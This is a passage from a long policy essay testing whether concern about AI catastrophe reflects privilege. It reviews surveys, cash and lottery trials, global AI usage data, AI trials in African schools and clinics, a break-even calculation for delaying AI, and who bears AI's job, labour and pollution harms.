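The distraction claim rests on an idea from the 1990s, when the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for others. The idea seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when economic worries displaced some concern about climate change.

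The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it exposed nearly everyone to a frightening new danger at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55 percent still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent said COVID. Yet the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by more than half.

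Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They suggest that attention may be finite even if worry isn't. (Weber was one of the researchers, so she helped to collect the evidence against her own hypothesis.)

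That distinction helps the critics. Whittaker's complaint was about the people who decide which risks count as big enough, and they may still care about bias while spending all their time on something else. However, COVID and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and bias are both about AI, so a news story about one may remind people of the other.

### Regulators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but describes the question as open for funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms.

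Events in 2023, when warnings of extinction first got wide attention, only slightly support the critics. In October, five months after the extinction statement, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's research institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November supports the charge more, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic risks.

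This evidence is weak support for either side. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of the August money may have been in the works before the warnings. ChatGPT also drew attention to AI in general, so present harms could have gained attention, but less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies two causal links that must hold for the distraction argument to work. Talk of extinction must have some effect, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and that effect must draw effort away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link with investment, which is that ChatGPT caused the boom and the boom then caused the worry. It concedes that talk of catastrophe could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems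 and explicitly plays down current harms.

Whether attention to AI catastrophe is a "distraction" also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A committee that gives half its hearings to the subject isn't distracted if AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, but even one hearing is too many if the chance is negligible. People who disagree about the danger will still disagree about which hearings were a distraction, however carefully someone counts them.

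### What a warning does, and who gives it

Reading about catastrophe does change some opinions, at least for an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards these readers took a dimmer view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly moved, which is more evidence against displacement. Oddly, the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, although one would expect such a text to change that first. (The questions on control and on testing differed before and after the reading, so the wording may account for some of this.)

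The Harvard audience moved further. Kestin and Soares report that its median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent over the event. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and none raised them. The event had no comparison group, and people who have just heard an author speak may feel like agreeing with him. But if one evening can change estimates this much, the estimates probably depend on more than how comfortable a person's life is.

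*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. The paper also cites a five-country survey in which people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects.

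Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI risk, including catastrophic risk, and they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Campaigners who take that advice would be drawing attention to present harms to build support for action on future ones, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics complain about.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reached a related conclusion from focus groups. The polling firm had planned to start with people's current concerns and build up to catastrophe, but found that it needed a real example of harm to make catastrophe plausible. The present harm seems to have helped people take the future one seriously, but focus groups aren't randomised experiments, so this evidence is only suggestive.

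The privilege charge can also be taken as advice to trust a warning less when it comes from someone rich. Nobody seems to have tested this by attributing the same warning of catastrophe to a billionaire and to a cleaner. The closest experiment concerns AI's effects on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 American adults to read good news, bad news or nothing about those effects, and attributed the news to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's opinion of the effects by 30 points when it came from a journalist and by 28 when it came from a scientist. The messenger made a difference to only one of many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI.

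The bad news also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity in general, so worry again spread from one subject to another. But scientists and journalists are both educated professionals, so the experiment can't show whether a speaker's wealth would matter.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing the trade-off between safety and benefits. In December 2025, people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States judged invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they prioritized safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People generally preferred safety, especially if they saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. This is some evidence against the forgone-benefits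 version of the charge, which implies that people in at least the poorer countries would prefer innovation. However, like the American polls, the experiment left out the probability of catastrophe and what people would lose through delay, so they may have thought safety required no sacrifice.

### When people suddenly have more money

Surveys can't settle whether affluence causes worry about AI. Rich and poor people also differ in things like upbringing and friends, and a regression holds constant only the traits that somebody measured. A proper test needs some people's incomes to change while everything else about them stays the same on average, and lotteries come close to providing this.

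*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) compared Swedes who had won large lottery prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. Sweden's statistics agency sent the survey in 2016 with a letter that did not mention lotteries. The 3,362 people who answered had played between 5 and 22 years earlier. For every $100,000 won, opposition to capital taxes rose by 0.044 standard deviations, a small but clear effect.

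The effect on environmental attitudes was 0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.035 either way. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that a $400,000 prize, spread over 20 years, is roughly equal to the pay gap between a Swedish nurse and a Swedish doctor. On that estimate, going from a nurse's income to a doctor's would raise environmental concern by at most about 0.16 standard deviations, and probably by much less. The questions were about policy, such as cutting carbon emissions, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Still, the money had almost no effect on environmental concern, which Inglehart's theory and the affluence hypothesis predict it should increase.

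The winners' opinions changed most clearly on taxes that could cost them money. If opinions about AI change in a similar way, a windfall might turn people against a tax on their technology shares long before it made them afraid of extinction.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* describes a trial in which a nonprofit gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Political preferences largely stayed the same. Richer Americans tend to be more conservative about economics, but the money didn't make people correspondingly more conservative, so a comparison of rich and poor would have been misleading about the effect of income.

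The interviews in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same trial, bear on how comfort might produce worry. Some participants said they stayed out of politics because they had no mental energy left for it, as we would expect of people short of money if the charge is right. But an extra $1,000 a month didn't make recipients more politically engaged on average.

Money may also relieve less everyday worry than the theory requires. Lindqvist (2018) reports that winners of large Swedish lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but that the effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

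These results are about taxes, the environment, politics and well-being, so they apply to AI only by analogy. People tend to form their political outlook in adolescence and keep it, whereas opinions about AI are new and may be easier to change. Inglehart's theory is also about security in childhood, which a lottery prize won at fifty can't change.

### A study that would test the charge

Researchers could test the charge directly by adding questions about AI to a cash trial. Suppose they recruited 4,000 American adults with household incomes below $100,000 and assigned them at random to three groups for two years:

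- 1,000 people get $1,000 a month in cash.
- 1,000 people get the same value in shares of companies that test AI systems for safety, which would presumably gain from stricter rules. They can't sell until the study ends.
- 2,000 people get $50 a month.

A separate organisation would ask about AI at the start and end of the two years, in a long survey on many subjects, so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. The table shows the three tasks and the result each version of the charge predicts.

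| Version | Task | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Divide $100 of the researchers' money between a charity that works to prevent AI catastrophe, one that works on present harms of AI, and a food bank | The cash group moves money from present harms to catastrophe, compared with the $50 group |
| Forgone-benefits | Choose between an AI that brings new cures now with a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, and the same AI in ten years with a 1 percent risk | The cash group is more willing to wait than the $50 group |
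| Self-interest | Rate how convincing a one-page warning of catastrophe is | The shareholders find it more convincing than the cash group does |

The study includes the food bank because money for preventing catastrophe need not be taken from money for present harms. With groups of this size, the study would probably detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between the cash group and the $50 group.

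The payments would cost about $50 million. Adding the first two tasks to the next survey of lottery winners would be much cheaper. A second trial, in India, could include the kind of people Arora writes about. If the cash group answered the same way as the $50 group, it would be hard to argue that money makes ordinary people worry about AI catastrophe.

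## Who receives the benefits of AI, and what delay would cost the poor

Andreessen says slowing AI down causes deaths, and Arora says only comfortable people are in a position to despair of it. Both assume that poor people have a lot to gain from AI and would lose it through delay. So far, people in rich countries are much more likely to use AI than people in poor ones, and the trials in poorer countries have had mixed results. The argument also depends on what gets delayed, because a ban on building more powerful AI needn't stop anyone from using the AI that already exists.

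### Who uses it

The earlier figures for AI use in rich and poor countries come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI during the quarter. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports Microsoft's figures for the second quarter.

| Period | Developed countries | Developing countries | Gap in points | Ratio |
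|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide Microsoft describes is widening in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' rates of use has hardly changed, because use has grown by about a quarter in both. People in developing countries are less likely to use AI, but Microsoft's averages imply that they make up about four-fifths of the world's working-age population and more than two-thirds of AI users.

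These estimates are rough. Microsoft starts from anonymous data on its own products and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The Star reports that the data come mainly from Windows computers, Bing and Copilot, only partly cover Apple devices, and are weak for China, Russia and Iran. Many people in poor countries go online only by phone, so the estimates are probably least reliable for them. Microsoft also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

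Using its own usage data, Anthropic (2026) found that use of its chatbot Claude per person was still strongly correlated with national income in November 2025. It saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away. In the report's September 2025 edition, Anthropic had estimated that 1 percent more GDP per person was associated with 0.7 percent more use. At that rate, people in a country with ten times the GDP per person use Claude about five times as much.

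According to Anthropic, in 2025 Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, so the average Singaporean used it 23 times as much as the average Nigerian. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* reports that in another edition of the index, the top 20 countries' share of per-person use rose from 45 to 48 percent.

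Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used Anthropic's data to argue that income does not predict AI use well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Software development is also the most common use of Claude in every country Anthropic tracks, so Anthropic's usage figures partly measure where programmers work.

ChatGPT has many more users, and its figures look better for poor countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found especially fast growth in low- and middle-income countries. OpenAI said that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. However, fast growth is easier from a small base, and the study measured users as a share of people with internet access, which leaves out people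 who are offline.

Lack of internet access explains much of the gap in AI use between developed and developing countries. Microsoft's report puts internet access at 90 percent in developed countries and 66 percent in developing ones. If only people with internet access use AI, about 31 percent of them do in developed countries and 23 percent in developing ones. The gap shrinks from 12 points across the whole population to about 7 among people online, so roughly two-fifths of it comes from people who couldn't use a chatbot however good it was.

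The United States has a similar gap. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, the share of workers who used AI in their jobs rose with income, from 11 percent in the lowest band to 27, 41 and then 62 percent in the highest. Occupation probably explains much of the difference, since a chatbot can do more for an accountant than for a roofer. In the poll, 49 percent of white-collar workers used AI, compared with 18 percent of blue-collar workers.

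The poorest Americans were also the most reluctant to rely on AI in medicine. The pollsters asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Twenty percent of people in the lowest income band would still want a human alone to read theirs, compared with 8 percent in the highest.

### Whether it helps

Chatbot use is a poor measure of who benefits from AI. Someone can talk to a chatbot every day and gain nothing, and an Indian farmer who has never used one can benefit from the monsoon forecast Arora describes. Better evidence comes from trials in which some people get an AI tool and similar people don't.

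Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor had no effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15 percent better with it, but those whose businesses were struggling did about 8 percent worse.

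One possible explanation is that, although both groups asked for advice, the struggling owners asked about much harder problems. This comes from logs that the researchers explored only after the trial, so it is less certain than the main result. If it is right, GPT-4 was least able to give good advice to the people who most needed it, and a more capable model might have helped them.

The results in schools are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, reports a randomised trial in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4, in teacher-guided after-school sessions over six weeks. Their scores on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI rose by 0.31 standard deviations compared with students outside the programme. For English alone, the gain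 was 0.23, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

The World Bank team equates the gains to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is so large for six weeks of lessons partly because students learn little in an ordinary year. The comparison students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the extra practice and the teachers' attention. Students at every level benefited, but girls and students who already had good marks gained most.

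*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of similar size in Ghana. Of about 1,000 pupils, some used an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp for an hour a week over eight months, on top of their normal lessons. Their maths scores rose 0.37 standard deviations more than the other pupils' scores.

In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found that the design of an AI tool affected how much students learned. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than students without one, but did 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Anthropic reports that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than in richer ones, so how much students there learn may depend heavily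 on whether they get hints or answers.

The argument that delay kills should be easiest to prove in medicine. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant, running on GPT-4o, that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others didn't. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The researchers estimate that using it everywhere at Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

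Patients' health did not clearly improve. When the clinics followed up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so even a useful assistant's effect would be hard to detect with this measure. Penda also had to coach its clinicians and encourage them to act on the warnings. A clinic without Penda's electronic records and managers might benefit less from the same software.

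These trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o or older technology. Current models are much more capable, so the trials may well understate what AI could do for poor people now. But the gains in Kenya and Nigeria were largest for people who were already doing better than their peers, and a more capable model would not necessarily change that. On this evidence, existing AI gives some poor people cheap and substantial help, mainly with learning, but nobody has yet shown that it saves many of their lives.

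### What a pause would stop

If governments banned the training of more capable models tomorrow, Penda's clinicians could keep their assistant, and Nigerian schools could open more after-school classes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, runs a free chatbot and has released models that anyone can download. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that people in Africa use the chatbot two to four times as much as people in other regions. The ban would not delete the copies of DeepSeek's models that people have already downloaded.

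Microsoft blames low AI use in poor countries on unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and a lack of digital skills. A pause in frontier research would not create these obstacles, and governments and companies could work on all three while it lasted. People who want AI to reach the poor and people who want a halt to frontier research could therefore support many of the same policies.

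But building better AI can also help spread it, as Microsoft's data from South Korea show. On a leaderboard based on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37 percent in early 2026, and Microsoft attributes the rise partly to the models' better Korean. Speakers of Hausa or Amharic might benefit in the same way. A carefully written ban could let companies improve a model's language skills while barring dangerous new capabilities, though regulators might find it hard to separate the two.

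A pause could also make existing AI more expensive. Investors subsidise free chatbots partly because they expect to profit from later models. If those models were illegal, companies might start charging for the chatbots, and some people couldn't afford them.

The most serious reply is that the largest benefits would come from things not yet invented. A chatbot that catches a misdiagnosis is useful, but a vaccine that ended malaria would save far more lives, and finding one might require more powerful AI than exists today. On this view, stopping at today's models would deny poor people future advances, just as stopping medical progress in 1920 would have.

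Some medical discoveries don't need powerful general AI. Researchers found halicin, one of the antibiotics Jecker and colleagues mention, using a small neural network trained on about 2,300 molecules. A ban on frontier models could allow that kind of work to continue. But halicin is not yet an approved drug, and general-purpose AI is improving so quickly that it would be rash to assume specialised tools can match it. The reply is therefore plausible, but it rests on a forecast about future AI rather than the record of existing AI.

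Inventing a cure also doesn't deliver it to the people who need it. Combination drug therapy made HIV treatable in rich countries from 1996, but in 2003 only about 100,000 of the millions of people who needed treatment in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving it. Pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria have cheap treatments but still cause many of the deaths among young children. More intelligence could help with delivery too, by making medicines cheaper or poor countries richer, but it is harder to say how quickly.

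(A slow rollout doesn't make delay harmless, though. If a cure always takes ten years to reach poor people, inventing it five years later means that they get it five years later. Delay costs fewer lives only if health systems improve in the meantime or doctors find other ways to treat the disease.)

### How much safety would justify a year's delay?

The two sides of this argument can be put into one calculation. Let D be the number of lives that more capable AI would save each year, T the length of the delay in years, and N the number of people in the world. Delay then costs D × T lives. If it lowers the probability of extinction by x, it saves x × N lives on average. The two are equal when

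x = D × T / N.

The UN estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. About 62 million people of all ages die each year, and the world's population is about 8.3 billion. Suppose more capable AI would prevent half of the child deaths. A one-year delay would then result in 2.45 million more child deaths. The expected number of lives saved by the delay would equal that loss if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.97 percent. The table gives the required reduction for other assumptions.

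| Deaths that more capable AI would prevent | One-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of deaths under five (2.45 million a year) | 0.03 points | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
| All deaths under five (4.9 million) | 0.06 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| A tenth of all deaths (6.2 million) | 0.07 points | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| All deaths (62 million) | 0.75 points | 3.7 points | 7.5 points |

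The bottom row assumes that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, so it is close to the most deaths that anyone could attribute to delay. Most realistic values of D are much lower. D should include only deaths that more capable AI would prevent and existing AI couldn't, and only if the more capable AI would have been ready during the years in question. If there is a one in five chance that it would have been ready, D falls to a fifth of its value.

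The more uncertain half of the calculation is x. The formula gives the reduction in risk that delay would need to achieve, but we can't use it to tell whether delay would achieve it. If researchers learned nothing useful during a pause, x would be zero and people would die for no benefit. If only the most careful companies stopped and reckless ones overtook them, the risk could rise, and delay would then add deaths through both the wait and the higher risk.

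In one of Bostrom's models, discussed earlier, each year of safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a one-year delay lowers it by 0.25 percentage points. That is about eight times the reduction needed to make up for half of child deaths (the top row), but only a third of the reduction needed to make up for all deaths (the bottom row). At that rate, a one-year delay breaks even if the initial risk is about 0.6 percent in the top row, or about 15 percent in the bottom row. Someone who thinks that AI will soon cure ageing, that the risk is 5 percent and that safety research is slow can therefore oppose a pause without being careless about other people's lives.

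The calculation also counts every death equally. Counting years of life instead gives child deaths more weight, because a child who dies loses perhaps 65 years, while the average living person has about 40 left. The break-even for half of child deaths then rises from 0.03 to about 0.05 points. If a poor child's death is instead given ten times the weight of other deaths, the break-even rises to 0.3. But extinction would also prevent future births, and including just those expected in the next hundred years would more than halve every figure in the table.

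These changes affect the result less than two other assumptions do. The first is whether AI would prevent half of child deaths or all deaths, which differ by a factor of 25, and the second is whether a pause would make AI safer.

Delay would also harm some regions more than the worldwide average suggests. More than half of the children who die before the age of five live in sub-Saharan Africa. If AI would save half of them, a year's delay would lead to about 1.4 million more deaths in the region, which has a population of about 1.3 billion. Counting only the people who live there, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.11 percentage points to be worth it, nearly four times the worldwide figure. The forgone-benefits version is right that delay would harm poor people more, if AI really would save their children. But even for them, a year's delay would be worth it in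 this example if it lowered the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in a thousand.

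## Who bears the harms of AI, now and in a catastrophe

The distraction version of the privilege charge assumes that AI's present harms fall on poorer people and that comfortable people escape them. Jobs are a bad example, because AI is best at office work, which is more common in rich countries and usually pays better than other work. The treatment of data workers, benefit claimants and people who live near data centres fits the charge much better. But most AI catastrophes short of extinction would probably hurt poor people most too, so the poor have at least as much reason as anyone to want to prevent them.

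### Which jobs AI could do

Economists usually start with exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or change. High exposure doesn't show whether the worker gains or loses. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO), uses exposure scores for nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. The scores combine a survey of 1,640 workers with expert judgment and AI models. If nearly every task in a job scores high, as in much clerical work, AI might replace the worker. If some tasks score high and others low, as for a psychologist or an office manager, AI is more likely to help with part of the job.

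The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have their own estimates. Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, gives a figure for advanced economies in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, and allAfrica (2026) reports her figure for low-income countries. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) separates jobs AI could automate from those it could make more productive.

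| Source | What it counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgieva and allAfrica | Exposed jobs | 60% | 23% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Exposed jobs | 32% | 15% |
| World Bank | Jobs at risk of automation | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| World Bank | Jobs that AI could make much more productive | 18.7% | 16.2% |

"Poorer" means low-income countries in the top two rows and low- and middle-income countries in the others. The levels depend heavily on how each institution defines exposure. Still, the risk of automation is clearly higher in rich countries, while the potential gains are nearly equal.

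The IMF's figures have hardly changed since January 2024. According to The National's *AI to affect about one in four jobs globally IMF says* (2024), the fund then estimated that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in poor ones were exposed to AI, and expected roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies to benefit. Georgieva's worldwide figure of 40 percent still comes from that research, so it doesn't reflect how much AI has improved since.

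Within countries, better-paid workers are also more exposed. Gmyrek and colleagues found that 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households in Senegal have exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. The difference is much smaller in Chile, where rich and poor people do more similar work. In the 16 Latin American and West African countries with suitable data, exposed occupations below the median income had only the mildest kind of exposure. The clerks and professionals whom AI might replace mostly had incomes near or above the median.

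Lower exposure doesn't fully protect poor countries, though. Thirteen percent of college graduates in low-income countries hold jobs that AI could automate, and nearly three-quarters of those graduates are already online, so an employer could replace them fairly quickly. The people AI could help are often offline. In Mali, 12 percent of workers have exposed jobs, but only a tenth of them have internet access. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) likewise finds that a small group of professionals accounts for virtually all the value of AI use in developing economies.

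The office jobs at risk in these countries are also the ones that ambitious poor families hope their children will get. Clerical work gave many women in today's rich countries a way into decent employment, and Gmyrek and colleagues fear that AI will close this route elsewhere before it has fully opened. They also think standard exposure scores are too high for poorer countries, because workers there do less analytical work than people with the same job title in rich countries.

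### Who has lost work so far

The clearest losses are among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to track employment from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. The number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in less exposed ones grew by about 10 percent. There are therefore about 19 percent fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations than if their number had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

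AI may not have caused all of this. The gap shrinks when the researchers take education into account, and some of it began to appear before many people used generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) finds in industry data that young people's employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to older workers and other industries. The same measure fell by between 15 and 18 percent during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI was in use. In those recessions, however, exposed industries also cut older workers, whereas this time they seem to have kept them.

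*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment among the graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. These findings can both be true, because a finance graduate who waits tables isn't unemployed, and trouble among the most exposed graduates may barely show in an average of all graduates.

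Other evidence is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment, and another in which writers on one online platform lost about 5 percent of their monthly earnings within four months of ChatGPT's release. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Smith (2026) argues that AI has already reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in jobs that are exposed to AI but that it does little to complement.

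Companies have begun to openly blame AI for job cuts. American employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and insurers announced more cuts than in any other month on record. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that companies attributed 28 percent of the month's cuts, about 21,000, to AI. Yet total cuts from January to November were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, and a company may find it easier to blame AI than to admit weak sales.

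Comfortable people are not sheltered from AI's harm to workers, and their children may be the first it has reached. But not all exposed workers are comfortable. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, includes customer service among the exposed occupations in which young workers have fared worse.

How much a lost job hurts also depends on what the worker can fall back on. The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* puts the share of people entitled to at least one social benefit, such as a pension or unemployment pay, at about 86 percent in high-income countries and under 10 percent in low-income ones. A laid-off accountant in Utrecht faces a difficult year, but a laid-off clerk in Bamako may have several relatives to support, no benefits, and few similar jobs to apply for.

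### Harms that comfortable people mostly avoid

Some other harms of AI hardly reach comfortable people. In November 2021, OpenAI began sending descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled them. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would keep such text out of ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them. When Sama ended the contract early, it moved most of the team to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs.

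This case is awkward for people who work on AI safety because the filter was a safety measure. It protected ChatGPT's users, most of them much richer than the Kenyans, from the kind of text the Kenyans had to read all day.

A Dutch scandal shows how automated decisions can go wrong for people who depend on the state. The tax authority used a self-learning program to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who checked high-scoring claims received no explanation for the scores. Low income also raised the score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay years of benefits, sometimes because of a missing signature. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

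Harsh laws and suspicious officials caused much of this damage, so the program was only partly to blame. But the scandal largely spared parents with high incomes, who received little in benefits and so had little to repay.

Data centres can also harm their neighbours. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened one in Memphis, close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with low incomes and a long history of industrial pollution. To get electricity quickly, xAI brought in gas turbines, which give off nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. It ran them without air permits, saying that they were temporary and didn't need any. Campaigners counted 35 turbines in the spring of 2025, and that July the county approved a permit for 15. The city tested the air and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it didn't measure ozone, so it is still uncertain how much the turbines harmed anybody's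 health.

Memphis is not typical of the industry, though. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in Northern Virginia, much of it in Loudoun County, where the median household income is among the highest in the United States. Residents there can more easily afford lawyers, but they also live with the noise and the power lines.

### How wealth protects people in a disaster

Extinction would kill everyone, rich or poor. A lasting loss of human control would also affect everyone, although people who have no say in how their country is run would have less power to lose. Disasters that leave survivors tend to harm people much less equally.

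In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths from them. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would lose 944 people a year if its income per head were $2,000, and 180 if it were $14,000. Countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. Formetta and Feyen (2019) found that worldwide death rates from floods, storms and other climate-related hazards had fallen more than sixfold since the 1980s, and that the gap between poor and rich countries had narrowed but was still considerable.

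Covid-19 followed this pattern less closely. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had 15 percent of them, roughly their share of the world's population, even though their populations are older and Covid mainly killed old people. Levin and colleagues (2022) found that infected people of the same age were about twice as likely to die in developing countries as in high-income ones. There were gaps within rich countries too. The Office for National Statistics found that in the first weeks of the pandemic, the age-adjusted death rate in the most deprived parts of England was more than double the rate in the least deprived.

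### An engineered pandemic

Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus that spreads as easily as influenza and kills far more often. Travellers would probably carry it to rich cities early, as they carried Covid to Milan and New York. Wealth would begin to matter once people tried to avoid catching it, because street vendors, unlike accountants, can't work from home. Informal workers often have no social protection, so many had to risk infection or go hungry during the Covid crisis. In 2020 the UN reported that informal workers lost 60 percent of their earnings in the first month of the crisis.

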